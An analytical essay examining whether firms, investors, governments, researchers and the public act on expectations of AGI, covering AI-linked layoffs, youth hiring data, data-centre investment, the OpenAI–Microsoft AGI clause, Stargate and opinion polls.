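Doctors similarly left a language model's abilities unused in a trial with written cases rather than in a clinic. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 along with their usual resources. Those doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. Some of the doctors who had it must have ignored good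 advice or failed to get it. They may have failed to get it because they had to write their own instructions for GPT-4, whereas the researchers had written careful ones when testing it alone.

Distrust may also do harm in mental health care. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more after using a chatbot designed for therapy than people on a waiting list did. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, told Aarhus University that he was not impressed by the trials so far, and a waiting list is a weak comparison. He advises people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious about chatbots, which makes sense because chatbots readily agree with delusions. For someone with mild depression and no prospect of seeing a therapist, the same caution could do more harm than good.

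## How firms, investors and governments have acted on the prospect of AGI

Firms, investors and governments often have to judge AI systems that nobody has built yet, whereas a doctor who ignores a good diagnosis from GPT-4 has misjudged one that exists. A company plans next year's hiring now, and a data centre takes years to earn back its cost. They can't avoid forecasting, so a decision isn't mistaken just because it relied on an ability that AI did not yet have. A critic has to show that the decision-makers would have chosen differently if they had expected AI to stay as it was, and that they had poor reasons for expecting more.

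### Jobs cut before AI can do them

In a survey of 750 chief financial officers of American firms, 44% planned at least some AI-related job cuts for 2026. *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year* (Angelo, 2026) reports that these plans imply a loss of about 502,000 jobs. That is 0.4% of the total, but nine times the number of layoffs that employers attributed to AI in 2025. The survey also found that executives overestimated how much AI had raised productivity. John Graham, a co-author of the survey, said companies were excited about things they had started to do with AI or "hope to do in the near future", which had not yet shown up in revenue.

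Genre and Parpais describe a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French companies in early 2026. The companies had seen limited benefits so far but expected larger productivity gains and moderate job losses over the next three years.

Many managers plan around AI abilities they have not yet seen, but they usually expect much less than AGI. A finance director who thinks software will soon process invoices doesn't need an opinion on whether it could also run the company. The surveys are good evidence that firms act on forecasts, but weak evidence that they act on a belief in AGI.

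Companies also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) doubts that labour data support the figure in its title. According to S&P Global, 83% of the companies in its index of 1,200 large firms had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier, a decline too widespread for AI alone to explain. In CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear*, an interviewee named Cappelli calls some of the announcements spin, "the kind of thing investors want to hear". Another interviewee, Zhao, thinks many companies are moving money between products rather than replacing people with software. Fortune (2026) describes successful companies that cut staff simply to increase profits.

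Share prices hardly moved on average when companies announced AI layoffs, according to *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026). Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and colleagues studied hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs, and found that the two became more common together. Some companies cut staff before they invested, to free up the money. Managers' optimism about AI on earnings calls had no significant relationship with productivity, while employees' feelings about AI had a strong one. Ma concludes that layoffs are self-defeating because they turn the remaining staff against the tools. That may be right, but bad management could instead be causing both the employees' gloom and their low productivity.

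*‘AI Won’t Take Your Job’ and Other Things CEOs Say* (Zepeda, 2026) cites a Gartner survey of 350 executives at billion-dollar companies that already used AI agents or other automation. Four in five had cut staff, and the companies that cut most had nearly the same financial returns as those that cut least. If the companies that cut most had done so where AI could replace people, they should eventually have earned higher returns.

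A useful test of a layoff plan, described in Human Resources Director, is whether it names the work AI changes. A company that acted on demonstrated ability could also give the tool's error rate on that work, measured before the cut. If it can't, and competitors without the tool cut just as deeply, the tool's ability was probably not the reason for the layoffs. Managers may instead have expected AI to take over the work, or used it as a pretext. If they sincerely expected it, they would act on that expectation elsewhere too, for instance by giving up office leases early.

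### Why the effect appears in hiring

Suppose an employee resigns, and the manager expects a tool to be able to do the job soon. Recruiting and training a successor costs $20,000. Leaving the post empty costs $2,000 a month, because the work is worth that much more than the salary. If the tool arrives in six months, waiting costs $12,000, which is $8,000 less than hiring. If it takes 18 months, waiting costs $36,000, which is $16,000 more than hiring. Waiting therefore saves money only if the tool arrives in less than ten months. Todd compared forecasts with progress and found that what company leaders promised in six months took between six and 18, so a manager who relied on such a promise could save money or lose it.

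Dismissing a trained employee early is a much worse bet. The company saves no recruitment costs and loses $2,000 every month until the tool arrives, so even a manager who knows exactly when that will be should keep the employee until then. A company that dismisses useful staff before the tool arrives either has made a mistake or has another reason, such as a shortage of cash.

Employment has changed roughly as this arithmetic would suggest. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) describes interviews that Anthropic held at 58 of its American business customers. Two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two described eliminating a job that someone held. One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after it deployed a working agent to check documents against its approval rules. The companies were all Anthropic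 customers, so the proportions may not hold for other firms.

Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, find no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI. But employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. This gap came mainly from reduced hiring and had been 15% a year earlier.

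The 19% measures how far youth employment in the more exposed occupations has fallen behind that in the others, not the share of jobs that disappeared. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young people fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. If each group had started with 100 young workers, the more exposed group would now have 89 and the other 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. About half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

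Brynjolfsson and his co-authors don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and allow for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education, and some of it appeared before generative AI was widely used. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other studies in the United States and Britain find similar effects on young people's hiring starting in 2022. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year and could do few jobs well, so any effect that early must have come largely from expectations or from something other than AI.

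Evidence from other countries is mixed. In France, *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, also finds that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But fewer contracts have also ended, and total employment does not differ significantly between the firms that use AI most and other firms. In Norway, where 35% of workers used generative AI in 2025 compared with 15% across the European Union, researchers found no sign that young workers were especially vulnerable, according to Norwegian SciTech News (2026).

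If AI's present ability were the main cause, hiring should fall furthest where people use AI most. Norway doesn't fit that pattern, though its labour market differs from the American one in many other ways. The American data fit better, because the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. But managers probably also expect the most from AI in those occupations. To separate the effect of present ability from that of expectation, researchers could compare firms with and without a working AI tool that recruit for the same occupation. If firms without one had cut junior hiring just as much, expectation would be the better explanation.

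### Data centres that need a larger market

Firms also commit money to their forecasts through computing contracts. In October 2025, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) announced that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including a share of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI still owed $6 billion at the end of that year. At $24.1 billion a year, OpenAI would take more than ten years to spend $250 billion, so it must expect to need far more computing than it does now.

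Demand from the rest of the market is harder to measure. Corden (2026) bases the estimate in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* on the company's filings. If that estimate and the $24.1 billion are both right, Microsoft's other customers brought in only about $10 billion of AI revenue. Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025. When a company sells computing to a loss-making firm that it partly owns, the sales are real, but investors' money covers part of the cost, so the sales are weaker evidence of demand than equal sales to hospitals and banks would be.

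Many of those other customers have yet to see a return. Ma cites an Atlanta Federal Reserve study in which about 90% of executives thought AI had not yet made their companies more productive. Taipei Times (2025) reports an MIT survey of 300 corporate AI projects, in which the executives in charge said 95% had earned nothing back. The article also reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, claims investment this large can pay off only by destroying jobs on a massive scale. If Hinton is right, investors are already counting on machines that can do much of the work people do, whether or not they call those machines AGI.

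Total spending on data centres cannot show how much of it depends on the prospect of AGI, because the same chips train new models and serve today's customers. A company's own projections would be more informative, because they would show whether a data centre could repay its cost with AI no better than today's or only once AI replaced most office workers. Only in the second case would the investment depend on believing in AGI. Outsiders could look for that belief in share prices by applying Ma's method to different events. If investors are relying on AGI arriving by a certain date, shares in companies that build data centres should fall when a respected forecaster moves the expected date back by five years and nothing else changes.

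### A contract that depended on AGI

The agreements between OpenAI and Microsoft mention AGI by name, which makes them the clearest commercial decisions about AGI itself. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to help pay for computing. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The companies therefore needed a way to tell when that had happened, and the definition in OpenAI's charter was too loose for a contract.

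| Date | How the companies would decide that AGI existed | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's announcement gave no test | Microsoft's right to sell the technology |
| 2023, reported in December 2024 | systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit | Microsoft's rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and independent experts verify it | payments to Microsoft, its exclusive rights and its access to research methods |
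| April 2026 | no test needed | nothing in the published terms |

The $100 billion was roughly the most that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* adds that OpenAI was losing money at the time and expected no annual profit until 2029. Under this test, a machine that could do every job would not count as AGI if competition kept its profits low. The test is a poor description of intelligence, but it makes sense as protection for investors who feared that OpenAI might declare AGI before they had earned their money.

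They had reason to worry. If a company with annual revenue of $30 billion owes its partner a fifth of that revenue until it reaches AGI, declaring AGI would save it $6 billion a year, so nobody should rely on its word alone. The expert panel introduced in October 2025 dealt with this problem. The same revision extended Microsoft's rights to models and products until 2032 and included models built after AGI, so Microsoft would have lost much less from a declaration than before.

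In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the definition and the process were unchanged, but two months later they dropped both. In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2026) said its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence until 2032 but lost exclusivity. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both conclude that the clause no longer applies. The Decoder traces the renegotiation to OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft thought might break their contract.

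The final terms also give some evidence of what OpenAI expected. Under the 2025 agreement, its payments would have stopped as soon as the panel verified AGI. If OpenAI had been confident of passing that test in 2027, accepting the final terms would have meant giving up about three years without payments. It may have doubted that it would pass so soon, or it may have valued the cap and the freedom to use other clouds more. Records of what each side asked for in return for giving up the clause would show which. The public evidence suggests that belief in AGI shaped the 2019 contract, but that the two sides dropped the clause for ordinary commercial reasons.

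### Stargate and the moratorium on state laws

On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, President Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to spend up to $500 billion on data centres in the United States. At the press conference, Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, said, "AGI is coming very, very soon." Four months later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

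Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that promises of AGI helped motivate both measures. Alex Hanna works at the research institute Gebru founded and wrote the book *The AI Con* with Bender. They describe AGI as a vague term that lets executives collect investment and public money while avoiding accountability. For example, they cite Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who said people needn't worry about AI's emissions because AGI would solve climate change.

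Hanna and Bender's evidence is stronger for Stargate than for the moratorium. Son's remark shows that one of the main investors presented AGI as a reason for the project, although he might have backed it for the cloud business alone. They quote no legislator who supported the moratorium because of AGI. Members of Congress could have wanted it to spare companies from fifty different sets of rules, to keep ahead of China or to please donors. To show that the belief mattered, a researcher could compare members of the same party with similar donors and see whether those who expected AGI soon were more likely to vote for the moratorium. Drafts and letters from lobbyists would also help if they showed that the argument for it depended on AGI specifically, rather than on AI in general.

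The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a machine that will solve every problem seems to justify whatever it takes to build it. It argues that people who promised earlier technical fixes had to explain how the technology would work, whereas promoters of AGI can say the AGI will work that out. The institute says that the federal government became the industry's "chief enabler" under both Biden and Trump, and that talk of a race gives officials an excuse to ignore harms from current systems. It also thinks warnings of extinction encourage the race, because they make AI seem so powerful that America can't let China have it first.

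Schmidt's claim can escape scrutiny because it sets no date by which AGI must have cut emissions, so no one can show that it has failed. It is less clear how often such arguments change policy. A government that wanted cheap electricity for data centres and few rules for its companies might have used AGI to defend policies it would have adopted anyway. The Senate vote shows that the argument doesn't always succeed.

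### When a bet on AGI is reasonable

The AI Now Institute warns that AI development today relies on more computing and data, as the Strategic Computing Initiative did in the 1980s. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on that programme, partly out of fear of Japan. The programme promised broad advances in AI but failed even by its own standards.

Defenders of current spending can answer that adding computing power and data has since worked. Hanna and Bender describe ChatGPT as proficient at one thing, predicting words, and the institute's report refers to the "shallowness" of AI models. Both descriptions date from 2025 and are much harder to accept after the proofs and software repairs of 2026. An investor who held off until AI could do mathematics would have waited too long.

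Investing can also make sense for someone who thinks AGI is unlikely. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and will bring in $6 billion over its lifetime if AI stays about as useful as it is now, or $30 billion if AI learns to do most office work. The investment breaks even on average if the chance of the better outcome is one in six. If the true chance is 25%, an investor who believes it is 60% greatly overestimates it but is still right to build. If the true chance is 10%, the same investor loses an average of $1.6 billion by building.

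However, progress in AI doesn't guarantee the $30 billion. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a given piece of AI work falls fourfold each year. If they are right, and competition forces firms to pass the saving on to customers, customers must buy four times as much work each year for revenue to stay level. Investors could be right about the technology and still lose their money, as many railway investors did.

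A bet can also harm others even when it is reasonable for the people who make it. A firm that leaves junior posts empty may save money, but the young people it would have hired miss the experience they need for their next job. Neely points out that firms train their future managers in these posts, so leaving them empty may later hurt the firms too.

The ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation was a poor bet even for people who expected AGI soon, because the faster legislators thought AI would improve, the more reason they had to let states respond. It would have stopped states from regulating AI until 2035, however quickly the technology changed, unless Congress voted to lift it. A company can reverse its decisions more easily if progress slows, by halting data centre construction or hiring again.

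## What researchers and the public say about pursuing AGI

Most of the AI researchers who answered a 2025 survey did not make AGI their top priority, but most also opposed halting research on it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, invited its whole community to take the survey for a report by 24 senior researchers on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 people who replied, about a fifth were students, two-thirds worked mainly in universities, and just over half were in North America.

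*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes the report's findings on research priorities and on scaling (using more computing power and data). TechSpot gives the results on halting research and on ownership. The last row below comes from the report's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks led.

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
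| What to put first | 77% "designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile", 23% "the direct pursuit of AGI" |
| Halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms are in place | 70% opposed |
| AGI developed by private companies | 82% wanted public ownership |
| Whether "scaling up current AI approaches" will produce AGI | 76% "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| Whether "the current perception of AI capabilities matches the reality" | 79% disagreed |

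The 77% may not support Gebru's position, because an AGI could itself have an acceptable balance of risk and benefit. A researcher who wants AGI under strict safeguards could give the same answer as one who wants no AGI at all. The question about a halt distinguishes the two better. If the same respondents answered both questions, at least 47% (77 + 70 − 100) put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit first and also opposed a halt. Some of them may still have favoured a slower pace and objected only to requiring "full" safety mechanisms, which most technologies never have.

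Reports differ on what the 82% of respondents wanted. TechSpot says they wanted AGI "publicly owned", while The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* says "publicly controlled". Governments control private nuclear power stations through licences and inspections without owning them. That kind of control would be close to what Altman and Pachocki now say they want, whereas public ownership would take AGI away from OpenAI.

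Press reports attribute the AGI answers to all 475 respondents, but respondents chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those on perception and 31% those on robots and other AI with a body. If a third of the 475 answered the questions on AGI, the 77% represents about 120 people, all of whom were interested enough in the subject to choose it.

The question on perception also did not distinguish overestimating AI from underestimating it. Brooks's chapter takes the answers to mean that AI is overblown. But Henry Kautz, who led another chapter, said in Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* that most of the public and most scientists underestimate the best systems. Respondents who agreed with Kautz would also have had to disagree with the statement. The next question, "In what way is the mismatch hindering AI research?",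 assumed that there was a hindrance, and 74% answered that hype drives the direction of research. This supports the complaint of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues that talk of AGI distorts the field, though less strongly than if the survey had first asked whether the mismatch hindered research at all.

### Why the forecast has aged faster

The 76% is a forecast about the methods of early 2025. TechSpot wrote at the time that the performance of the best models had plateaued, which is no longer plausible after the mathematical results of 2026. Those results don't refute the forecast, because Genewein and colleagues still don't count current models as AGI. Respondents could also argue that developers have since done more than scale up, because they now also train models by trial and error. That defence is only partly convincing, since AAAI's own report cites a 2025 paper on the method.

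In the same survey, 61.8% of respondents thought that at least half of the techniques needed to match human reasoning would be symbolic, meaning that they use explicit rules and logic. But the theorems of 2026 came largely from general language models, although a symbolic program, Lean, checked many of the proofs. About 60% of respondents doubted that anyone would soon solve the problem of factual errors, and chatbots were still giving voters wrong information in October 2026.

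Technical results can't settle whether a company should own an AGI, so the answers about ownership and priorities don't go out of date in the same way. The answer about a halt depends on both values and expectations about when AGI will arrive. A researcher who thinks AGI is decades away has little reason to stop useful work now, but if she comes to expect it in two years, she may change her answer without changing her values. Of the four questions on AGI, the one about a halt, which produced the 70% result, therefore most needs asking again.

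### Other surveys of researchers

O'Donovan and colleagues published their survey a year after AAAI's but ran it in June and July 2024. They emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies, about 4% of those invited. Of these respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest did neither. The survey did not define AGI, and respondents who consider it inevitable may not want it.

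Four in ten researchers said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% said it should, according to Tech Brew (2025). Those who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely to favor developing AI quickly. We would expect this if Gebru's argument is right, but a general enthusiasm for AI could also lead people to both opinions.

The same researchers wrote down their biggest worry about AI. Only 3.4% named existential risk, fewer than the 5.1% who named hype. Among those who did not think AGI inevitable, 10% named hype, compared with 2% of those who did. The 3.4% figure depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers, because they counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Together with existential risk, these total 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into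 several categories. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%.

Researchers gave a very different impression in a 2023 survey, when they were asked for a probability. Half of them put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5% or more. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, objects that such a question promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Asking for a single worry has the opposite fault, because it hides any others. A researcher who worries most about fraud could still put the chance of extinction at 5%, so the two surveys' results don't necessarily conflict.

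A more recent panel, surveyed in April and May 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, forecast when experts will agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system can cost at most five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if they do, about even odds that they will agree by 2050. Together these figures imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050.

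This panel's forecasts may be too cautious. Its experts also predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. Before the survey closed, an Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours. The panel's questions about AGI concerned when it would arrive and what might help or block it, so the answers can't show whether researchers have changed their minds about a halt or public ownership.

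### Is AI moving too fast?

In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report the other answers in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

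Several polls have asked about the speed of AI development in slightly different ways. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports on a poll that let people say they were not sure, and Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) describes the poll's sample. YouGov (2026) asked twice within a month, while Fox News made voters choose between caution and speed.

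| Poll | Sample and date | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September 2026 | too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 adults, 17–23 February 2026 | too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| YouGov | Americans, 9–11 May 2026 | too fast 71%, too slow 2% |
| Fox News | voters | careful development to manage risks 80%, rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China 20% |

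AP-NORC and Pew found that almost the same share of people think AI is moving too fast, but the shares giving other answers differed. In Pew's poll, 21% chose "about right" or "too slowly", compared with 35% in AP-NORC's. People who are unsure may choose one of these answers, usually the middle one, when a poll has no "not sure" option. Excluding those who were not sure, 75% of Pew's respondents said "too quickly", compared with 65% in AP-NORC's poll. The polls were seven months apart, so opinion may also have shifted.

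Party differences also vary between polls. When YouGov asked again at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. Between the two polls, heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown and Trump had opposed one, which may have changed some Republicans' minds. The two pollsters also use different samples, which could account for part of the change.

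Fox News attached a reason to each option in its poll, so voters who wanted both caution and a lead over China had to choose between them. AP-NORC asked about similar aims separately. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. Only two in ten voters in the Fox News poll chose moving fast to stay ahead, which suggests that many people who care about the race would still put caution first.

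None of these questions mentions AGI. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern is losing his job to self-driving lorries. Such lorries are well-scoped systems of the kind Gebru prefers, so a person can think AI is moving too fast without objecting to AGI in particular.

### Whether to build it at all

Questions about whether anyone should create such machines produce less agreement. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 46.2% of Americans rejected the statement that humanity should not have the power to create AI, but only 35.6% agreed that, given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create it. People can consistently reject both statements if they think creating AI is permissible but not a duty. Reporting only one of these results could make the public seem noticeably more or less keen on AI. Both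 statements also concern AI in general, including tools such as spam filters, rather than AGI specifically.

The public is warier of superintelligence. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* describes a 2023 poll in which 67% also wanted rules on research into more powerful models. Yet 55% backed a proposal in Congress to widen access to AI education, research and training, and 24% opposed it. The 63% figure doesn't measure opposition to AGI, because a machine that only matched human abilities would not be superintelligent.

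Such polls matter most as evidence about consent, which Häggström found missing from Bostrom's argument about superintelligence. A surgeon must not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the patient's reasons are poor. But the refusal doesn't show that the operation would have done harm, and consent wouldn't have made it a good idea. Most Americans in the 1950s disapproved of marriage between Black and white people, but their disapproval did not make such marriages wrong. A poll of Americans also can't establish consent for the rest of the world.

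Researchers know more than most voters about what AI systems can do, so their forecasts deserve more attention, although Todd found that they too had underestimated recent progress. But they have no special authority over how much risk other people should bear. Many of them would also lose work if AGI research stopped, which is a reason to be cautious about the finding that 70% opposed a halt.

### Whether people think AGI is already here

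Polls that ask people directly whether AGI exists are hard to find, even though Gebru says this belief does harm. Some polls cover related beliefs. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, from about 2023, reports that the American public expected AGI within five years and supported regulations and bans to slow AI. This belief that AGI was near went together with a wish for restraint, the opposite of the association O'Donovan and colleagues found among researchers. The same belief may therefore affect people who build AI differently from people who don't.

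In another 2023 survey, the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked experts whether scientists would agree by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. 45% called it likely and 49% unlikely. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5.4% of researchers worried most about the public misunderstanding AI, but this is only evidence of what researchers think other people believe.

A poll that asked "Does AGI exist?" would be hard to interpret. Answering yes is right by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard but wrong by the Forecasting Research Institute's, and many people would be guessing at what the letters stand for. A more useful poll would ask about a specific ability, such as whether the best AI available today could look after an accountant's clients for six months without supervision. Someone who says yes to that is probably overestimating the AI's memory, whether or not they would call it AGI.

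The pollster could then ask when the same people last checked an AI's answer before acting on it. If those who overrate AI check less than others who use it equally often for similar work, that would be evidence of over-reliance outside the laboratory. Every round of the survey would need the same wording, a "not sure" option and fresh tests of the systems.
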